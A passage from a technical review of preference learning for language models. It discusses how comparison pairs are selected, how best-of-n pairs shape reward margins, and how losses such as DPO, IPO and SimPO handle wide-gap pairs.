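In the first synthetic test, where each response had its own reward, Han and colleagues compared four ways of choosing pairs: the ideal design, the substitute based on the reference model, uniform sampling, and sampling responses by the reference model's probabilities. The ideal design and the substitute did almost equally well. Uniform sampling improved as the budget grew but needed more labels. Sampling by the model's probabilities did badly and hardly improved with more labels.

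That last method concentrates on the responses the model is most likely to give. The reference model in the test had very uneven probabilities, as language models do, so labellers almost never saw unlikely responses. If three responses have probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, only 3% of the sampled pairs include the third. By the square-root rule above, a design that compares each of the other two with the 49% response should use about 17% of its labels on the rare one. A rare response may also be the best in the pool, and training can make it more likely only if somebody has compared it with another response.

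The close match between the substitute and the ideal design is limited evidence for the substitute, because the test deliberately used rewards that were close together. When rewards differ little, the best policy stays near the reference model, as the substitute requires. A pool of two good responses and six bad ones is further from meeting that condition.

A second synthetic test used 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 candidate responses per prompt. It also included two rival methods, Dope, which is D-optimal, and ActiveDPO, which picks comparisons using the rewards implied by the language model in training. The new design's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than Dope's, depending on the budget, and 58% to 61% smaller than ActiveDPO's. The test is somewhat unfair to ActiveDPO, which normally updates its choices as labels arrive but here had to make them all in one batch.

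The researchers then fine-tuned a real language model, the old and small GPT-2-large, on IMDb film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to measure reward. In one version, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 of the resulting pairs for DPO, while the baseline used the first 175 pairs. In the other, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, while the baseline used the first two responses. The selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model in both versions, over 30 repetitions of the first and 80 of the second.

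The eight-response version comes closest to testing which pairs to draw from a candidate pool. Its baseline is equivalent to a random pair from the pool, because the model generated all eight responses independently. The result shows that selecting a pair from the pool can work better than picking one at random when the budget is very small, but the experiment tested no other selection rule, such as best against worst or the closest pair.

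For the last test, the researchers selected either 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained Pythia-2.8B on them. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses on 500 prompts. Models trained on the selected pairs had higher win rates than models trained on the first half, or the first 60%, of the file at all three sampling temperatures tested. Each prompt came with two fixed responses, so this test was about which prompts to include. If the order of the file isn't random, part of the gain may come from a better mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

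### Closest pairs or varied pairs

Several experiments show how entropy sampling, which labels the pairs that the current model finds closest, can go wrong. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine closeness with a second consideration. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

(width of the confidence interval) − |estimated margin|,

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The result is positive only if the interval includes zero, meaning that the model can't yet tell which response is better. A pair whose margin is large but poorly known scores low, because more labels would refine the margin without changing the winner. A pair with a small margin also scores low once the model has measured it precisely enough.

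The benefit is clearest when the pairs share no features. Suppose there are d pairs, all with a margin of 1 except one with a small margin ε. Das and colleagues' method, which labels whichever pair has the widest interval, labels all the pairs almost equally often and needs about d/ε² labels to get every winner right. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling each easy pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε² labels. For 100 pairs and a smallest margin of 0.1, Das and colleagues' method needs 10,000 labels and Zhao and Jun's needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

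On Anthropic-HH, they kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final linear layer to predict preferences, adding 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little. Labelling the closest pairs started slowly and caught up later, which makes sense because a poorly trained model gives poor estimates of which pairs are close.

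Choosing pairs by closeness alone did much worse in a synthetic test by Zhao and Jun, where it settled far fewer pairs than any other rule, including random selection. They built 60 easy pairs with varied features and 40 hard pairs that differed from one another in very few features. Labelling the closest pairs used most of the labels on the hard group, so the model learned little about the other features and remained unsure about many easy pairs. The researchers designed the data to show this weakness, but the same problem could arise in a pool of bad responses that all fail in the same way.

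Zhao and Jun count every pair equally, arguing that a reward model should be able to rank the second and third responses as well as find the first. In a mostly bad pool, this again favours comparisons between bad responses, so their best-of-8 test better measures whether a model can find the best response. They sampled eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, had each trained reward model pick one, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. On both models' scores, their rule had a higher average than all five alternatives at each of three budgets. Its advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smallest, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

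Where the candidate pairs come from also matters. Shen and colleagues, whose D-optimal selection did best among eight rules, repeated their experiment with pairs of responses to different prompts. Learning became more efficient under every selection rule, and the rule that picks the closest pairs gained the most. Such pairs could be useful when good responses are scarce. If each of two prompts has a single good response, only a comparison across prompts can set one good response against another.

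The labels in this experiment came from reward models, which score each response separately, so comparing responses to different prompts was no harder than comparing responses to the same prompt. People may struggle to say whether a good poem is better than a good tax explanation. Standard DPO also can't use these pairs, because the constant Z in its derivation differs between prompts and no longer cancels.

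Shen and colleagues also found that their D-optimal rule worked better with frequent retraining and small batches, as small as 125 labels. Retraining their small reward model took only minutes. A developer who must send out all the comparisons for labelling at once, as Han and colleagues assume, loses this advantage.

Another way to use earlier results is a Swiss tournament, as in chess, where players with similar scores meet in each round. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts this into a method called Swiss InfoGain, which pairs items to make p(1 − p) as large as possible and drops pairs whose outcome is nearly certain. In a simulation with 100 items, it used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs analysed with the Bradley-Terry model recovered the items' true values more accurately, but only after more than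 17,500 comparisons.

Swiss InfoGain also calculates ratings differently, by updating chess-style Elo scores. That probably doesn't explain the gain, because Elo scores with random pairs did worse than Bradley-Terry at small budgets. A more serious limitation is that the simulation contained no text. Each item was only a hidden number drawn from a bell curve, and every repeated comparison gave a fresh label. The simulation also had no large group of bad items to use up the close comparisons, and it measured accuracy over all 100 items, with no extra weight on the best.

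### How selection can magnify a judge's bias

Active selection carries an additional risk when an AI judge replaces human labellers, because the judge's errors may cancel out in an ordinary sample of comparisons but not in the sample an algorithm selects. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer five percentage points too often on half of the comparisons, perhaps the factual questions, and five points too rarely on the other half. Over the whole sample, these errors cancel out. If an algorithm takes 80% of its pairs from the first half, the judge picks the longer answer three points too often on average, and the reward model learns this bias.

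Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express this in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* as the average of δX over pairs, where δ is the difference between the judge's preference probability and people's, and X is the list of differences between the two responses' features. Even if this average is zero in the data used to calibrate the judge, selecting some pairs more often than others can make it nonzero. Checking an AI judge on a random sample of human labels therefore doesn't guarantee that its labels will be sound on actively selected pairs.

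Their remedy, called NAOD, estimates the human reward and the judge's bias together, using a small set of human labels to tell them apart. Like the trace criterion of Han and colleagues, its criterion weights uncertainty by its effect on the policy, but it counts only the information about human preferences that remains after allowing for the judge's bias. A comparison in which the better answer is also the longer one gets little weight if the judge may be biased toward longer answers. The criterion also keeps the factor p(1 − p), so comparisons with predictable labels get less weight.

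Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, with labels from 17 AI judges. They varied the budget from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. In the table, regret is how far the policy implied by the learned reward falls short of one based on a separate set of human labels. Accuracy is the share of held-out human choices that the learned reward predicts.

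| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Closest pairs (entropy) | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Labelling the closest pairs made the reward model worse than it was before the new labels. Bias is one likely reason, since even a small bias can decide a close comparison. But every rule in the table used the same joint model of rewards and bias, so bias may not be the whole explanation. Pairs that the model scores almost equally also provide little information about how large its reward weights should be.

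These results are good evidence for random selection. Reward models trained on randomly selected pairs predicted human choices slightly better than those trained on D-optimal selections, and only 0.05 percentage points worse than those trained on NAOD selections. Random selection had more than twice NAOD's regret, but regret depends on a reference reward that the researchers had to estimate, while accuracy uses people's actual choices. The reward models also had only two features to learn for each judge, which may have left little room for better selection to help.

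A weakness of NAOD is that it must first learn the judge's bias from earlier human and judge labels. In a simulation with few such labels, it did worse than a simpler rule that ignored bias when choosing pairs. It did better than that rule only when the earlier sample was about twice as large as the new one.

Random selection needs no estimate of rewards or bias. It also keeps the mix of comparisons unchanged, so judge errors that cancel in the calibration data still cancel in training, apart from chance. However, it rarely compares the best response with the runner-up, which is a more serious drawback when most responses in the pool are bad.

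## What best-of-n selection does to the set of comparisons

When most responses are bad, many candidate pools contain no two good responses to compare. Suppose each response has a one in ten chance of being good, independently of the others. Among eight responses, the chance of at least one good one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and the chance of at least two is 19%. About four prompts in five therefore have no pair of good responses, whatever rule the developer uses to pick pairs. Doubling the pool to 16 responses raises these chances to 81% and 49%.

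This calculation treats every prompt as equally hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that the share of prompts with at least one good response is the average of the prompts' individual chances. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that variation between prompts can only lower that average. If half the prompts have a success rate of 20% and the other half have no chance at all, the model still produces one good response in ten, but only 42% of prompts get at least one good response among eight. The 57% is therefore an upper limit, but the 19% can be exceeded, because in the same example 25% of prompts get at least two good responses, all of them easier prompts where the model needs the least help.

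With eight responses per prompt and a 10% success rate on every prompt, the three pairing rules from the first section give the following average mix of comparisons.

| Rule | Good against good | Good against bad | Bad against bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Best against random | 3% | 54% | 43% |
| Best against worst | about 0% | 57% | 43% |

Using the best response as the chosen one nearly halves the share of bad-against-bad pairs. The remaining bad-against-bad pairs come from prompts where none of the responses is good. Pairing the best response with the worst almost never produces a good-against-good pair, because all eight responses would have to be good.

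### Two early recipes

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on best-against-worst pairs in *West-of-N*. They trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset, sampled 64 responses to each prompt in the other half, and used the preference model to pick the best and worst. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mix of human-labelled and machine-labelled pairs. Its accuracy on held-out human preferences rose by up to 2.3%, while earlier research had found a gain of about 1% from doubling the human data.

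The results depended heavily on pool size. With two responses per prompt, the preference model had to label every pair, however close, and the new reward model did worse than the original. As the pool grew to 64, results improved and GPT-4 agreed with more of the labels. Pace and colleagues prove that if the preference model's probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, a best-against-worst label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the pool grows without limit. The proof also requires that some pair of responses the language model can produce has a certain winner.

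Wide gaps therefore helped here by making automatic labels more reliable. Keeping only the most confident machine-labelled pairs helped further, although earlier researchers had found that the same filter made reward models worse when people supplied the labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering shrinks a human dataset that is hard to replace, and because human labels on close pairs may contain information that the preference model lacks. Part of the overall gain may also come from using machine-labelled responses written by the language model whose outputs the reward model would later score, since many of the human-labelled responses came from other sources.

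*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a threshold instead. It sampled 16 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and kept every pair for which σ(score difference) exceeded a cut-off such as 0.85, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7. In the eight-response pool from the first section, this rule would keep all 12 good-against-bad pairs and discard the other 16. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, DPO scored 5.49 with that cut-off, 5.34 with best-against-worst pairs and 5.07 with best-against-random pairs.

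### The reward that best-of-n pairs teach

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* works out what Bradley-Terry training learns from such pairs when a perfect judge finds the best response in every pool of N. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y, counting y itself. This is y's percentile, written as a fraction. Let F⁻(y) be the share that are strictly worse. Response y wins a pool when all N samples are no better than y and at least one of them is y, so its chance of winning is

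P_best(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

The analysis starts with a simplified recipe in which the rejected response is a fresh sample from the model, not a member of the pool. Write P(y) for the probability that the model produces y. Because the two responses are now independent, the dataset contains "y over y′" in proportion to P_best(y) · P(y′), and "y′ over y" in proportion to P_best(y′) · P(y). The odds in favour of y are

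[P_best(y) / P(y)] ÷ [P_best(y′) / P(y′)].

The Bradley-Terry model sets these odds equal to e^(r(y) − r(y′)). The reward that fits the data is therefore

r(y) = log(P_best(y) / P(y)),

plus a constant for each prompt. A better response always has a larger ratio, so with unlimited data the learned reward ranks every response correctly.

F depends only on the order of the responses, so the learned reward does not reproduce the sizes of the quality gaps. Suppose N is 8 and a model produces only the eight responses in the running example, each equally often. The table compares the true gaps with the target margins, which are the margins the reward would learn from unlimited data.

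| Pair | Quality gap | Target margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 against 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 against −2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| −2.4 against −2.5 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

Among responses adjacent in rank, the two worst end up with the largest gap in reward. The reward is based on the ratio of how often each response wins a pool, and the second-worst wins 255 times as often as the worst, even though both almost never win.

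In real best-against-random and best-against-worst data, the rejected response comes from the same pool as the best one. A perfect judge never prefers the rejected response, so the training loss keeps falling as margins grow, and no finite reward minimizes it. The paper therefore studies reward models whose scores stay within a fixed range. As N grows, the reward learned from best-against-random pairs approaches the simplified target, with an average squared difference in margins of at most a constant divided by N − 1. For best-against-worst pairs, the target is log(P_best/P_worst), where P_worst is a response's chance of being the worst in its pool, and the difference shrinks exponentially with N.

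### Why margins grow with N

For the simplified recipe, the target margin between y and y′ is

N · log(F(y)/F(y′)) + a remainder that stays bounded as N grows.

Comparing the best response with the worst adds N · log((1 − F⁻(y′))/(1 − F⁻(y))) to the leading term. The table gives the leading terms at N = 8. When no single response has much probability, the exact margins are one eighth smaller.

| Percentiles compared | Best against random | Best against worst |
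|---|---|---|
| 95th and 85th | 0.9 | 9.7 |
| 85th and 10th | 17 | 31 |
| 20th and 10th | 5.5 | 6.5 |

When most responses in a pool are bad, best against random separates the good ones from each other only slightly. If 10% of responses are good, they all lie above the 90th percentile, and the leading term between any two of them is at most 8 · log(1/0.9), or 0.84. The leading term between two bad responses at the 80th and 10th percentiles is about 17. When the share of good responses, s, is small, the largest possible leading term between two good ones is about N · s, the average number of good responses in a pool.

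Comparing the best response with the worst gives a margin of 9.7 between the 95th and 85th percentiles, which seems to solve this problem, but a reward model could get that margin right only by generalizing from other comparisons. The margin depends on how often each response is the worst in its pool. The worst of eight responses is above the 85th percentile only when all eight are, which happens about once in four million pools, so a realistic dataset would contain no such cases.

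### How the comparison graph thins

As N grows, the best response is selected from nearly every pool. If it is paired with a random response from the pool, the dataset compares it with each of the others but rarely compares the others with each other. If it is paired with the worst response in the pool, nearly every comparison is between the same two responses, the best and the worst overall.

A star-shaped set of comparisons is reasonable for finding the best response. With the simplified recipe and eight equally likely responses, raising N from 2 to 8 cuts the share of bad-against-bad comparisons from 40% to 7% and raises the share of good-against-good comparisons from 6% to 13%. However, the set loses information about the order of the other responses.

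*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* measures this loss with a quantity called connectivity, λ. For each pair of reward functions that the model could learn, the paper divides the average squared difference between their margins on the training comparisons by the same average on the comparisons that matter in use. Connectivity is the smallest of these ratios. When it is close to zero, two reward functions can differ greatly in use even though their margins on the training comparisons are almost the same.

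The proof does not establish how fast connectivity falls for a star, because the paper's lower bound on λ shrinks exponentially with N while its upper bound includes a term that does not depend on N. Older theory suggests that the star shape is not the main problem. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, when labels are noisy and rewards have a limited range, a star gives estimates of every item's reward as accurate as those from any other graph, up to a constant factor.

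That result depends on noise. An outer item that often beats the centre is probably close to it in quality, so win rates reveal the order of the outer items. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, study labels where the better item has the same chance of winning however large the gap in quality. All the outer items then lose to the centre equally often, so even unlimited data from a star cannot reveal their order. A perfect judge is an extreme case, because the best response always wins and the comparisons give no evidence about which response is second. A reward model would have to infer which is second from features these responses share with responses to other prompts.

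*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested connectivity on synthetic data. Connectivity fell when rejected responses were much too easy or much too hard. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions.

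| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the first two datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. UltraFeedback's top result is weaker evidence, because its training pairs resemble the test pairs in many ways besides connectivity. PKU-SafeRLHF also slightly outperformed HH-RLHF, even though it had about a quarter of the connectivity.

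### The accuracy bound

A reward model ranks two responses correctly whenever its error in their margin is smaller than the target margin. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* turns this into a lower bound on accuracy for the simplified recipe. With high probability, and for any threshold k > 0, accuracy is at least

Pr(|log(F(y)/F(y′))| ≥ k + M/N) − D · C(m) / (N² k² λ).

Here m is the number of training pairs, M limits the size of the bounded remainder, and D is a constant. C(m) measures how easily the model could fit m pairs by chance, and it falls as m grows. The first term is the share of test pairs whose target margin is sure to be at least Nk. The second term limits the share of test pairs on which the model's error exceeds Nk. It comes from Markov's inequality, by which this share is at most the mean squared error divided by (Nk)².

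Doubling N divides the second term by four if connectivity stays the same, so the larger pool improves the bound unless connectivity falls to less than a quarter of its previous value. With many training pairs, C(m) is small and the choice of N matters less. The paper therefore recommends a large N when labels are scarce. When they are plentiful, it recommends a small N and using the saved computation for more pairs.

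The bound does not show that a small N becomes more accurate when labels are plentiful, because C(m) multiplies the second term in the same way for every N. It also assumes that the target reward fits within a fixed range of scores, but the target's margins grow with N, and widening the range to fit them increases C(m) exponentially. The formula explains why margin and connectivity both matter, but a developer could not use it to calculate the best N.

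### Experiments with different pool sizes

The researchers tested the simplified recipe on synthetic data, using 16 items with known rewards and a test set that covered all pairs evenly. With few training pairs, larger values of N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 training pairs onward, N = 2 was at least as accurate as the larger values, and at 131,072 it was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8.

The researchers then used UltraFeedback prompts, responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and an existing reward model as the perfect judge. They trained only a final linear layer to predict that judge's preferences. Larger pools again helped when pairs were few: 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, though they required twice as many generated responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). But N = 2 never did better than the larger pools, perhaps because the test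 pairs did not cover the whole range of responses evenly. Pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when pairs were few, and about equally well when pairs were plentiful.

Whether the 2,048 pairs save labels depends on how the judge finds the best response. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, because every response except the winner must lose once. The paper says it takes at most log₂ N, which would be 4, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons per pool, a person working through pairs would make 30,720 comparisons to find the best responses for the N = 16 dataset, compared with 8,192 for the N = 2 dataset. Large pools save human effort only if people can pick out the best response without comparing pairs one by one, as they perhaps can with images. With long answers, they would have to read all 16.

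### Between mass and reshaped pools

Changing N widens every margin at once, whereas changing which responses enter the pool can widen particular ones. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* defines the between mass of two responses, F(y) − F(y′), as the share of the model's responses that fall between them in quality. It recommends placing more of the model's responses between those the reward model will have to tell apart.

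The margin depends on the share of responses below both members of the pair as well as on the between mass. The 95th and 85th percentiles have the same between mass as the 20th and 10th, but under best against random at N = 8, the higher pair's margin is 0.9 and the lower pair's is 5.5. Discarding the worst half of all responses before forming pools would move the higher pair to the 90th and 70th percentiles and raise its margin to 2.0. Discarding the worst 80% would move it to the 75th and 25th and raise its margin to 8.8. This requires generating two or five times as many responses, respectively, and a scorer good enough to recognize the bad ones.

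The researchers tested a milder form of reshaping, with pools of four, best-against-random pairs and only 512 pairs per dataset. They chose a band covering 30% of the quality range and sampled it either more or less often. Their acceptance rule raised the band's share of responses to about 68% or lowered it to about 8%.

| Task | Change that helped | Change that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More responses from the bottom 30% | More from the top 30%, or fewer from the bottom |
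| Reasoning (GSM8K, school mathematics) | Fewer from the middle | More from the top 30% |
| General instructions (UltraFeedback) | Fewer from the middle and upper range | More from the middle and upper range |

Adding more top responses lowered accuracy on all three tasks. On the safety task, this happened because a reward model mainly has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, and mediocre responses fall between the two. The UltraFeedback result is harder to interpret because its best and worst pools had only slightly different score distributions.

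The GSM8K result depends on how strong the response model was. Its answers typically scored about 25, similar to the correct answers in the test set, while the incorrect test answers averaged about 15. Using more of its top answers therefore meant having more answers that scored above both answers in the typical test pair. A weaker model could give the opposite result, because its answers that score between a plausible mistake and a correct solution might all be in its top tenth.

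## Why wide-gap pairs can stretch reward margins

When a judge gives best-of-n pairs perfectly consistent labels, the logistic loss falls a little further every time the margins widen. Its gradient shows how hard each pair pushes. Write m for the learned margin s(A) − s(B), where A is the chosen response. The loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is

−(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m).

If training changes only the last layer, m is the product of the weights and Δφ, the list of feature differences between the two responses. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore adds

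η · σ(−m) · Δφ

to the weights. Each pair pushes the weights along its own feature difference, and the push weakens as the margin grows. DPO has the same factor σ(−m), multiplied by β, with the gradient of log π(A) − log π(B) in place of Δφ.

| Learned margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Loss | Training time to reach m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.127 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 58 |
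| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 408 |

The last column is for one pair trained alone in small steps, which reaches margin m at time m + e^m − 1. One unit of time is how long the margin would take to grow by one point if the weight stayed at 1. At a margin of 6, the weight is about 200 times smaller than at zero, but the margin still grows. Training ten times as long would raise a margin of 2 to about 4.4.

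### Every DPO pair starts at zero

This formula uses the learned margin, which under DPO starts at zero for every pair. The pair 2.5 against −2.5 and the pair 2.5 against 2.0 therefore both start with a weight of 0.5. Using the quality gap instead would give the first pair a weight of 0.007 and wrongly suggest that it hardly affects training. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, note that even when pairs are selected for large differences in rating, the rating gap does not by itself change the initial weight.

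Wide-gap pairs lose influence only once the model has learned them. In iterative DPO they can regain it, because all margins reset to zero whenever a round uses the latest model as its new reference. Tsai and colleagues also carried over some pairs from earlier rounds, so a pair the model had already learned could return with its full starting weight.

When pairs are weighted equally, the size of the first update from each pair depends on how far apart the two responses are in the model's internal representation. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) grouped pairs with nearly equal prediction errors and found that, within each group, the gradient grew with this distance. Pairs of obviously different responses can therefore dominate early training.

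Two responses can differ widely in quality but have similar representations, as with a correct program and a copy with one fatal bug. The model may learn such a pair slowly. How quickly a wide-gap pair's gradient shrinks also depends on how many other pairs update the model in the same direction, so developers have to measure it during training.

### Why consistent labels have no finite margin

Suppose a share q of the labels on one pair favour A. The average loss is smallest when σ(m) = q, or

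m = log(q / (1 − q)).

The reward margin that best fits the labels is 4 if 98.2% of them favour A, but infinite if all of them do. Even with a true gap of 5, 100 independent labels would all favour A about half the time, making the best-fitting margin infinite.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that fitting a perfectly consistent preference with DPO requires the rejected response's probability to fall to zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't prevent this, because its strength, β, only sets how much the probabilities must change for each unit of reward margin.

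Most preference datasets label each pair only once, so even close pairs have no conflicting labels. Other pairs with similar features may push the margin in the opposite direction, but a model with enough parameters can still fit every label. Margins can therefore grow without bound on close pairs too, but they do so more easily on wide-gap pairs because the same few features separate many of those pairs.

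In practice, training stops after a finite number of steps. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can help even when labels are noisy. It studies models with at least as many effective features as labels, so some set of weights can fit every training label. If training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit and the error in the predicted probabilities does not vanish, but with a well-chosen stopping time the probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate.

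The proof by Wu and colleagues assumes normally distributed features and labels that follow the logistic model. It supports stopping early, but a developer can't use it to choose when to stop because the ideal time depends on the unknown true weights. They also connect early stopping with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and this penalty keeps the best margin finite.

Label smoothing also gives a finite best margin by treating each label as slightly uncertain. If the target is 90% instead of 100%, the best margin is 2.2. Real disagreement among labellers has the same effect, provided the model can't memorize the labels of individual pairs.

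Margins can be too large even when a finite optimum exists. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that when the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of labels, ordinary logistic regression is overconfident on average, even if the logistic model is correct.

### When a large margin is a problem

A large margin is harmless when it reflects a real gap. If judges prefer one response 99.3% of the time, a reward model should give it a margin of 5. Stretching that margin to 10 raises the predicted probability only to 99.995%, which barely changes how well the model predicts labels. But stretching a close pair's margin from 0.5 to 5 raises the predicted probability from a correct 62% to a badly overconfident 99.3%.

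The damage from wide-gap pairs is therefore more likely to appear in the relative weights the reward model learns. In the earlier example, where reward is coherence plus insight, a good response and a bad one differ by 3.5 in coherence and 0.5 in insight. If a reward model starts with zero weights and trains only on such pairs, its weight on coherence stays seven times its weight on insight.

When the margin on these pairs reaches its correct value of 4, the weight on insight is only 0.16 instead of 1. Two good responses that differ by 0.5 in insight then get a margin of 0.08 instead of 0.5. Further training that stretches the wide margin to 6 raises the narrow one only to 0.12. Repeating easy labels has made the model much more confident that good responses are better than bad ones, but has barely improved its ability to tell good responses from the best ones.

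Coherence is at least part of quality in this example, but a reward model may instead rely on length or format if these happen to separate good from bad responses in the training data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes how such shortcuts lower the training loss without teaching the model what people value.

Several checks can tell a real margin from an inflated one:

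- Compare predictions with fresh labels. The usual summary, which *RewardUQ* (2026) describes, is expected calibration error: sort predictions into bins and average the differences between predicted and observed preference rates. Close and wide-gap pairs need separate results, because many easy pairs can hide errors on a few close ones.
- Edit the responses without changing their meaning. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure how far such edits shift the margin and whether they reverse the preference. They give the most sensitive pairs less weight in training, and report more robust reward models as a result.
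- Divide all the scores by one constant. If this corrects the probabilities on both close and wide-gap pairs, only the scale was wrong. If it corrects one group and spoils the other, the model has also learned the wrong relative margins.
- Under DPO, track the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities separately. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero can satisfy the loss by itself, so a growing margin need not mean that the good response has become more likely.

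The effect of stretching margins also depends on how the reward is used. Doubling every score doesn't change which response best-of-n selects. In reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for drifting from the reference model, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty. Under DPO, the margins are changes in the model's own probabilities, so stretching them changes the model directly.

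### IPO's bounded target

In 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with

(m/β − 1/(2β))²,

where m is again DPO's learned margin. The loss is zero at m = ½ and rises on either side, so training pushes back when a margin overshoots. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out the drawback of a uniform target: it strengthens the push on pairs whose true gap is below ½ and weakens it on pairs with larger gaps.

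With many labels on the same pair, the average IPO loss is smallest when the margin m equals p − ½, where p is the share of labels that favour A. A gap of 0.5 gives a margin of 0.12, and a gap of 5 gives 0.49. IPO can therefore preserve some information about preference strength, but only if labels disagree. With one label per pair, the target margin is ½ for both pairs.

IPO's target margin is also relative to the reference model, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains. If the reference model made the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a model that met the IPO target exactly at β = 0.1 would still make the rejected response about seven times as likely.

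According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the original evidence included a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfit and IPO did not. Results on language models are less favourable to IPO, and show that bounding the margin does not by itself produce better answers. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four training set-ups. IPO beat DPO in one, 22.3% to 20.3%, and lost the others by between 4 and 11 points.

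### Target margins and caps

Other methods subtract a target margin γ inside the logistic loss:

−log σ(m − γ).

Subtracting a target margin γ from the reward margin m in the loss strengthens the push toward wider margins. A pair's gradient weight becomes σ(γ − m), so with γ = 2 a pair at margin 4 has a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.018. *APLOT* (2025) also observes that a larger target keeps this push strong over a wider range of margins. When labels agree, the loss still has no minimum at any finite margin. Llama 2's preference-strength term is also a target margin of this kind.

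Xie and colleagues compared several changes to the loss on 80,000 preference pairs. Their method, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the representations of its two responses, relative to a running average. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, an older test suite for reward models.

| Loss | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 72.3% | 75.2% |
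| Rated gap as target margin | 71.2% | 74.2% |
| Loss multiplied by rated gap | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Label smoothing | 70.0% | 74.4% |
| NormBT | 73.6% | 77.0% |

Label smoothing lowered accuracy for both models even though it bounds the margin. NormBT doesn't bound the margin but raised accuracy, mostly on reasoning pairs, where one small error can make an answer wrong. This suggests that how much each pair influences training can matter more than how large the margins are. But NormBT made almost no difference on Chat-Hard, a set of difficult chat comparisons, so the benefit doesn't extend to every kind of subtle pair.

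SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, uses β times a response's average log-probability per token as its reward and adds a target margin. Fan and colleagues found it very sensitive to that target on data with small gaps, where the win rate was 49.5% with a target of 1 and 3.2% with a target of 6. On data with large gaps, the win rate stayed between 30% and 32%. However, they used β = 2 for the small-gap data and β = 10 for the large-gap data, so a target of 6 required five times as large a difference in average log-probability on the small-gap data.

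Their alternative, ξ-DPO, caps the pressure on pairs that the model already separates well. If a and b are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the margin is

(a − b) / |a + b|,

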